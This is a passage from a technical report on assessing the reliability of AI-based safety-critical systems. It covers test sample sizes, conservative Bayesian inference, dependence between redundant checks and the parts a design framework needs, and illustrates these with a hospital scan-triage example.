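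Every retrained model also needs a new test. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day collects 300,000 hours in a month. If no car has a dangerous failure, the manufacturer can claim the lowest integrity level for the detector at the end of the month. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every month, it will replace each version just as that version has enough hours to support the claim.

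### Adding what the assessor already knows

The 3/*n* rule does not use anything known about a system before the test. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify such detailed beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only strongly supported beliefs. The calculation then uses whichever complete set of beliefs compatible with these gives the worst result.

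Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that a system will handle its next *m* inputs without failure. The idea is easier to follow for an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose an assessor believes with probability *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and wants to show that it is at most a higher limit *b*. In the worst case, the rate is exactly *ε* if the assessor is right and just above *b* otherwise, because an unacceptable system is hardest to recognise when it is only slightly too bad. After *k* trials without failure, the assessor's confidence in the limit is at least

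*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup> / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

With *ε* at one in ten million and *b* at one in a million, reaching 95% confidence takes this many trials:

| Initial confidence *θ* in the stricter limit | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

The method saves a lot of testing only if the assessor is already fairly sure that the system is ten times better than it needs to be. Salako and Muhammad say this confidence could come from successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, or a good development process. Analysing a neural network's weights in this way reveals little, so an assessor would have to rely mostly on the network's operation elsewhere and its development process.

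The result also depends on treating the trials as independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. Conservative methods for correlated tests exist, including one in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

A manufacturer that retrains a detector may be able to reuse some of what it learned about the old version. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites work by Littlewood and colleagues that applies conservative inference when evidence suggests that a new system improves on the one it replaces.

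Suppose the manufacturer is 95% confident that the old detector fails at most once in ten million trials, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The two doubts add up to at most 15%, so the manufacturer can be at least 85% confident that the new detector meets the same limit. By the formula above, the manufacturer then needs about 1.3 million failure-free trials to claim at most one failure in a million, less than half the usual number. But it must first have tested the old detector on about 30 million inputs.

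The 90% figure also needs a justification. The team can run both detectors on the same recordings and look for people whom only the old detector found. This will reveal many new errors, but only in the kinds of scenes somebody has recorded.

### Testing the parts separately

Testing the model, the monitor and the fallback one by one looks far cheaper. Suppose the model fails on at most one input in 1,000, the monitor misses at most one in 2,000 of the model's errors, and the fallback fails at most once in 2,000 of the cases in which it replaces a wrong output. Leaving aside false alarms, the system then fails at most

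0.001 × (0.0005 + 0.0005) = 0.000001

of the time, or once in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, the three tests need 3,000, 6,000 and 6,000 trials, which is 15,000 instead of three million. The combined claim is somewhat weaker, because three separate 95% bounds guarantee only 85% confidence that all of them hold.

The larger problem is that the monitor's 6,000 trials have to be errors that the model really makes. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 inputs needs six million inputs to produce 6,000 errors, so the saving in test inputs disappears. The fallback also has to be tested in situations where the model fails, because that is when it will be used. A pull-over manoeuvre that succeeds on an empty test track may not be safe after a collision.

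Fault injection can supply the errors needed to test the monitor. The team could delete pedestrians from the detector's output and count how often the monitor detects the deletion, which might take only a few hours. But a second camera can easily find a pedestrian deleted from a sunny scene, whereas the detector's real misses may happen in the dark and rain, when the second camera also works poorly. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 inputs, and the monitor catches all but one in 2,000 of the deleted pedestrians but only half of those the detector really misses, the system fails about once in 2,000 inputs. That is 1,000 times as often as the separate tests of the detector and monitor suggest.

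## What would a complete design framework have to include?

Even if a team measures each check on the model's real errors, it may not be able to tell from the separate figures how often the whole system fails. Suppose a hospital's radiologists read scans in order of arrival, except that a learned model moves those that look urgent to the front of the queue. The hospital can tolerate one urgent scan in 10,000 staying in the ordinary queue, but the model alone misses one in 100.

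The designer adds two checks for scans that the model marks as routine. The image check uses a second model, built differently, to examine the scan again. The record check is a conventional program that looks for alarming values in the patient's record, such as very low blood pressure. In tests, each check catches 90% of the urgent cases that the first model misses.

Out of 10,000 urgent cases, the model misses 100, and the image check catches all but 10 of them. If the checks are independent, the record check catches all but one of those 10, which meets the target. But a small internal injury may be hard to see and also have little effect on blood pressure at first. If the record check catches only half of the 10, the system misses five in 10,000.

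In general,

system miss rate = *p*(1 − *c*<sub>image</sub>)(1 − *c*<sub>record|image</sub>)

where *p* is the model's miss rate, *c*<sub>image</sub> is the image check's coverage of those misses, and *c*<sub>record|image</sub> is the record check's coverage of the cases that the model and the image check both missed. The tests don't provide this last number. A record check that catches 90 of the model's 100 misses could do so in any of these ways:

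| Caught among the 90 that the image check also caught | Caught among the 10 that the image check missed | Missed by the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 0 in 10,000 |
| 81 | 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 in 10,000 |

### Ten parts and who supplies them

A complete framework would require the designer to find out which row applies, and would also settle many other questions. It needs ten parts, listed below with their existing partial substitutes. "Yes" means the substitute gives designers a usable method, with figures or exact rules, for the faults or components it addresses. "Partly" means it gives a method but leaves out important faults or figures. A dash means it contributes little or nothing.

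| Part | Hardware and training methods | Voting | Monitors and fallbacks | Agent methods | Test methods | Standards and laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault model | yes | – | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Acceptable and degraded service | – | – | yes | partly | – | partly |
| Detection with measured coverage | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | – |
| Containment boundaries | yes | – | yes | partly | – | partly |
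| Redundancy with measured dependence | partly | partly | – | partly | – | – |
| Recovery | yes | – | partly | partly | – | partly |
| Rules for retraining and updates | partly | – | partly | – | partly | partly |
| System figure from component figures | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | – |
| Fault-injection tests | yes | – | partly | partly | partly | – |
| Assurance case kept current | – | – | – | – | partly | partly |

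All eight "yes" entries concern either hardware or Simplex controllers, which use the laws of motion to decide when a safe controller must take over. None concerns a model that misreads an image. No approach fully provides measured dependence, update rules or a current assurance case, even for hardware. Voting has many dashes because it only combines outputs, and test methods have some because testing doesn't contain or repair faults.

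### Faults and acceptable service

A fault model has to list the faults and state how often each occurs. For the triage system, it would need entries from at least five sources:

| Source | Example | Where the frequency could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A new scanner produces images with a different contrast | Audits of incoming scans |
| Model | The model has not learned to recognise small bleeds | Radiologists' later findings |
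| Hardware | A flipped bit changes a score | Machine records |
| Tools | The record system returns yesterday's blood pressure | Interface logs |
| People | A radiologist dismisses a correct alert after many false ones | Reviews of dismissed alerts |

Older lists of machine-learning failures are too narrow for a complete framework. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that they omit document retrieval, tool calls and the infrastructure that runs large models. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) fills part of this gap with a taxonomy based on 13,602 documented faults in 40 agent systems. In its survey of practitioners, 83.8% of respondents said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered.

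Collections of bug reports show which faults exist but not how often they occur, because a bug report doesn't record how many tasks ran without trouble. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore uses incident reports only to classify causes. Hardware is marked "yes" because operators can count failures against running time. ByteDance's system, for example, identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months. The other methods offer only parts of a fault model, and none gives a rate for the machine-learning model's own errors. Simplex sets limits on braking and acceleration, test tools come with lists of faults, and ISO/PAS 8800 has the team look for weaknesses and triggers.

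The hospital also has to define acceptable service by more than the miss rate. A system that marked every scan as urgent would miss nothing, but all patients would still wait in one queue. The definition could also limit false alarms to 10% of routine scans. In degraded service, radiologists might read all scans in order of arrival, with an extra colleague on duty, for no more than an hour.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines service for agents in a similar way. Its task specification states the required outcome, the conditions that must hold, the actions the agent may take and the resources it may use. A run can complete the task, or end safely if the agent abstains or passes the task on as the specification permits. The paper measures these outcomes separately, because stopping can preserve safety but leave the task undone. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success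 when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and hands over to a person. A framework would have to limit how often a system may hand over, or a triage system that referred every scan to a person would count as perfectly reliable.

Simplex gets a "yes" for service because it defines both the safe states and the backup manoeuvre exactly. Agent methods define the outcomes but don't set acceptable rates for them. Under AMLAS, one of the standards, the team must write measurable requirements but chooses the numbers itself.

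### Detection and containment

The framework has to specify which errors each check should catch, what share of them, how quickly and with how many false alarms. In triage, a check that takes three hours may find a bleed too late. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring undetected severe actions, unnecessary interventions, the delay before detection and the time people spend on reviews.

Hardware methods come closest to meeting this requirement, because ByteDance counted how many real incidents its checks caught. The driving monitor FAME also has a measured detection rate, but only for violations of its own rule in a simulator. Disagreement between models reveals some errors, and so does simulating an agent's action in advance. Test methods include a way to measure coverage but lack realistic model errors to test with. The standards include requirements for checks but no minimum share of errors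 that the checks must catch.

Containment boundaries specify what a wrong output can affect. The triage model should be able to reorder the queue, but not to delete a scan or send a patient home. A conventional timer could also move any scan that has waited two hours to the front, which would limit the delay from a miss whatever its cause. Whether two hours is soon enough depends on the illness.

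Pan and colleagues want an independent program, which the agent cannot switch off, to check every agent action before it takes effect. They recommend describing the agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account. Such barriers rate only "partly" because they depend on isolation, which can fail.

Hardware and Simplex have firmer boundaries. When ByteDance's engineers can't quickly find the faulty machine, their software saves time by removing the whole group that contains it, including some healthy machines. Simplex blocks a dangerous command before it reaches the brakes or the steering. TR 5469 defines a boundary between AI inside a safety function and AI that can't affect it, but the designer has to build the separation.

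### Measuring dependence

A framework must require teams to test redundant components on the same cases and report how often they fail together, because a second check of the same kind can add very little. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of language-model agents on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to the other. When at least one of two instances of the same model failed, both failed 90% of the time. If the two instances fail equally often, each fails in about 95% of the missions where the other does. An image check with the same dependence on the triage model would catch only about 5 of the triage model's 100 misses.

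If the record check catches 29 out of 29 cases that the model and the image check both miss, the hospital can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such cases, by the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule. A check that catches just 90% will almost always fail this test, and even one that catches 99% will pass only three times in four.

Only one urgent case in 1,000 gets past both the model and the image check, so finding 29 such cases takes about 29,000 urgent cases, nearly as many as the 30,000 needed to test the whole system directly. Ten hospitals with 3,000 urgent scans a year each could collect them in about a year if their patients and scanners are similar enough. Radiologists eventually read every scan, so they would find most misses without extra work.

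Voting researchers have measured the dependence between errors on particular tasks, sometimes with the redundancy-effectiveness measure, but their results don't transfer to new tasks, and neither do those of the agent experiment. The ByteDance hardware studies compare separate groups of machines but don't report how often two groups make the same error. Designers who use monitors seldom know how often the fallback fails on the inputs that the model gets wrong.

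### Recovery and updates

Recovery rules have to state which actions the system can undo, how long it has to undo them and what happens if it is too late. If the radiologist finds an urgent scan in the ordinary queue, the hospital can treat the patient at once but can't recover the lost time. If the patient has gone home because a preliminary report showed nothing urgent, the hospital can only compensate for the error, for example by phoning the patient and sending an ambulance. The framework should therefore require a person to confirm any report that could lead to a discharge.

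Hardware gets a "yes" because engineers can use checkpoints and even calculate the best interval between them. Monitors can start a fallback, but reloading the model restores the same weakness. Agent methods include rollback and compensating actions, but there is little evidence of how well these work when a language model uses them. AESIA's guide includes backups and automatic shutdown, but neither corrects a missed scan.

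A framework needs separate rules for updates because a better model can make the system worse. Suppose a retrained model misses 50 urgent cases in 10,000, down from 100, but the two checks together catch only 96% of those misses, down from 99%, perhaps because the new misses are harder to catch. The system then misses two cases in 10,000 instead of one. The earlier evidence for both checks is out of date even though the checks themselves haven't changed.

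Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair that needs new evidence. They want developers to document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. The example shows why it is hard to decide which parts are affected.

It can also be hard to tell whether updates have helped. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 times that test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the events varied more from month to month than the simplest statistical model allows. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement after the correction.

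Existing methods provide only parts of a rule for handling updates. ByteDance can roll back a code change that disrupts training, but this doesn't show whether the resulting model is safe. A Simplex guarantee still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the learned controller. With conservative Bayesian inference, a team can carry over confidence from an old version if it can justify believing that the new one is no worse. EASA asks for records that link each version to its data.

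### From component figures to a system figure

Rates of independent hardware failures are easy to combine. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, calculates that 1,000 processors that each fail once in 50,000 hours will together produce a failure about every 50 hours. Formulas exist for voting and monitoring, but they require figures for shared failures or conditional coverage that designers usually lack. Test methods can measure the whole system directly, but they need a very large sample. The standards offer no calculation for learned components.

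Without any assumption about how component failures depend on each other, the guarantees are weak. Suppose a task needs five components and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures all happened on different runs, no run would succeed, so the guaranteed success rate is zero. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* improves on this by measuring how often components succeed or fail together and calculating the lowest success rate consistent with those measurements. Measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41% on the same data, but the triage system needs 99.99%.

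*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents, shows how easily such sums can mislead. Subtracting the failure rates of its three layers from 100% gives a guaranteed success rate of at least 77%. The paper then adds back the rate at which each pair of layers fails together, since the sum counts those runs twice. At 3% for each pair, this raises the bound to 86%. The paper warns that the bound looks better as shared failures increase, even though the risk also increases.

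The correction can also be too large. A run in which all three layers fail appears in the sum three times, once for each layer, and the correction removes it three times, once for each pair, so it no longer counts as a failure. If every shared failure affected all three layers, the true success rate would be 83%, below the supposed minimum. The paper's preferred formula uses conditional probabilities, but the data for it are lacking, which the paper calls the "conditional estimation gap". In the triage system, the missing figure is the share of the image check's misses that the record check catches.

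A reliability figure for the whole system must also account for where errors begin. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) distinguishes errors that begin in one stage of a driving system from errors caused by an earlier stage. In a medical system, for example, if a scanner attaches the wrong patient's name to an image, the record check reads the wrong record, and a designer who attributes the error to the record check will repair the wrong component.

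Finally, the figure has to include faults outside the model. Losing one urgent scan in 20,000 on the way to the triage system would use up half of the permitted failures. The record check would then have to catch 95% of what the image check missed, instead of 90%.

### Tests and a current assurance case

The framework has to state which faults to inject, where, and what service the system must still deliver. For the triage system, the most valuable test cases are urgent scans that both the model and the image check missed. The hospital could archive these scans with the patients' records and run them through a test copy of the system. It would have to rebuild the archive after each retraining, because the new model will miss different cases. Other tests could delay the patient records or supply the wrong ones.

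Pan and colleagues describe three ways to make failures appear sooner: more tasks, harder inputs and harsher conditions, such as faulty tools. Hardware again has the best fault-injection tools. Researchers have tested monitors in simulators and tested agents by making their tools fail, but many known types of failure still have no injection tool.

The assurance case has to connect all this evidence to the hospital's limit and state what would invalidate the argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call for deductive argument steps and explicit counterclaims. One counterclaim here would be that the record check misses the same patients as the image check, and anyone who had to answer it in writing would notice the missing number.

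*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, includes a phase for maintaining assurance after approval. The hospital should reopen the case if there is a new scanner, a retrained model, a changed record format or too many misses. With 3,000 urgent scans a year, a system that meets the target would miss two or more in only about 4% of years, so two misses in a year are a reason to investigate. But a system that misses five in 10,000 would pass this check in more than half of all years, so the hospital can't rely on it alone.

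AMLAS and UL 4600 supply the structure of an assurance case, and statistical test methods supply some of its evidence. But classical assurance also requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby note is considered infeasible for machine learning. They consider this problem fundamental, and neither the standards nor the test methods solve it. The triage argument should therefore rest as much as possible on parts that engineers do understand, such as the timer.

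### Attempts at a general account

*Robust AI* divides the threats to a machine-learning system into system-level faults, attacks on its inputs or training data, and changes in its environment. It recommends detection, graceful degradation and adaptation against all three. But the triage model's 100 misses may fit none of these categories, because they can happen on ordinary scans, with sound hardware, no attacker and no change since training.

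A designer should also check the chapter's figures before using them. The chapter gives an error rate of one per 10<sup>17</sup> bits and concludes that reading a one-terabyte checkpoint should produce 80 flipped bits. A terabyte contains 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so the expected number at that rate is 0.00008, a million times smaller.

In the 1950s, John von Neumann proposed that one can build a reliable system from unreliable components. *Trustworthy AI Systems from Untrustworthy Components* (Kharchenko and Odarushchenko, 2024) extends this idea to AI through design diversity. In its main example, one version of a model behaves unsafely or unpredictably on 10% of inputs, but two different versions both do so on only 2%, which reduces the risk to a fifth.

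The result depends on the assumed 2% overlap in failures. If the versions failed independently, both would fail on 1% of inputs and the risk would fall to a tenth, but if they always failed together, the risk would not fall at all. The calculation also assumes that the system is safe whenever at least one version is right. That works for triage, where the hospital can treat a scan as urgent if either version flags it. It doesn't work for diagnosis, because when the versions disagree, the hospital can't tell from their answers which one is correct.

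*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) focuses on the conditions of use. Assessors first define the operating domain, which covers the application, the people involved, possible routes to harm, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. They then look for hazards in each combination of these and rate them by severity and likelihood. One such hazard is a skin-cancer model that misses cancers in patients with darker skin because its training data included too few of them. This approach would help the hospital find patient groups for whom an average miss rate of one in 100 is misleading. But Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future research, so the method can't show whether the system meets its target.

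Khlaaf also rejects failure modes and effects analysis for AI, because engineers developed it for random failures of hardware parts. Pan and colleagues make it central to their proposal. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Khlaaf's objection applies mainly to treating systematic errors as random, and Burton's causal model shows that the technique can organise causes and remedies for a learned model.

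The proposal by Pan and colleagues is the broadest of these. It sorts failures into four levels: components, the agent's cycle of planning and acting, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. They forbid multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of conditional independence, a mistake that would be easy to make with the two 90% figures. However, each of their three case studies applies one statistical method to one kind of record, and none takes a design through the whole process.

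*Mission-Critical AI* (Sardana, 2026), an opinion article, treats models as "unreliable elements embedded within reliable architectures". It recommends human authority, graceful failure, monitoring of the model's behaviour and built-in governance. The hospital could adopt all four and still not know whether it misses one case or ten in every 10,000.

### One framework or one for each domain?

A general framework would save each field from rediscovering the same problems. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that the general principles for dependable systems apply to AI as they do to conventional software, and that engineers should aim for the safe use of AI rather than "safe AI". The formula for the two checks supports this argument, since it would be the same for a car or a chemical plant.

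A complete framework would also need a shared vocabulary. Khlaaf follows an international standard that defines a fault as the manifestation of an error, whereas Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error. A hospital that bought a model from one company and a monitor from another could receive two lists of faults that describe different things.

The argument for separate frameworks is that evidence of safety in one use may not apply to another. Khlaaf compares AI with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. A driving system that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city. The same model may also need different fallbacks in different uses. A hospital can return to reading scans in order of arrival, but a car at speed can't wait for experts to make its decisions.

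Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the framework. The definitions, the list of ten parts, the formulas and the rules of evidence can be general. Fault rates, acceptable service, fallbacks and minimum coverage have to come from each domain. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) begins its analysis with the question of what the system is, which applies in any domain but has a different answer in each. Similarly, IEC 61508 already provides a general table, while the designer supplies the failure rates and determines which failures are safe.

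A comparable rule for learned models could let a designer claim only the coverage that a check has shown on errors the earlier checks missed, and none if nobody has measured it. The record check would then not count at first, and the hospital would have to claim ten missed cases in 10,000 despite the two 90% figures. The same rule would apply to a pedestrian detector backed up by radar, but measuring the radar's coverage would require collecting the detector's misses on the road.
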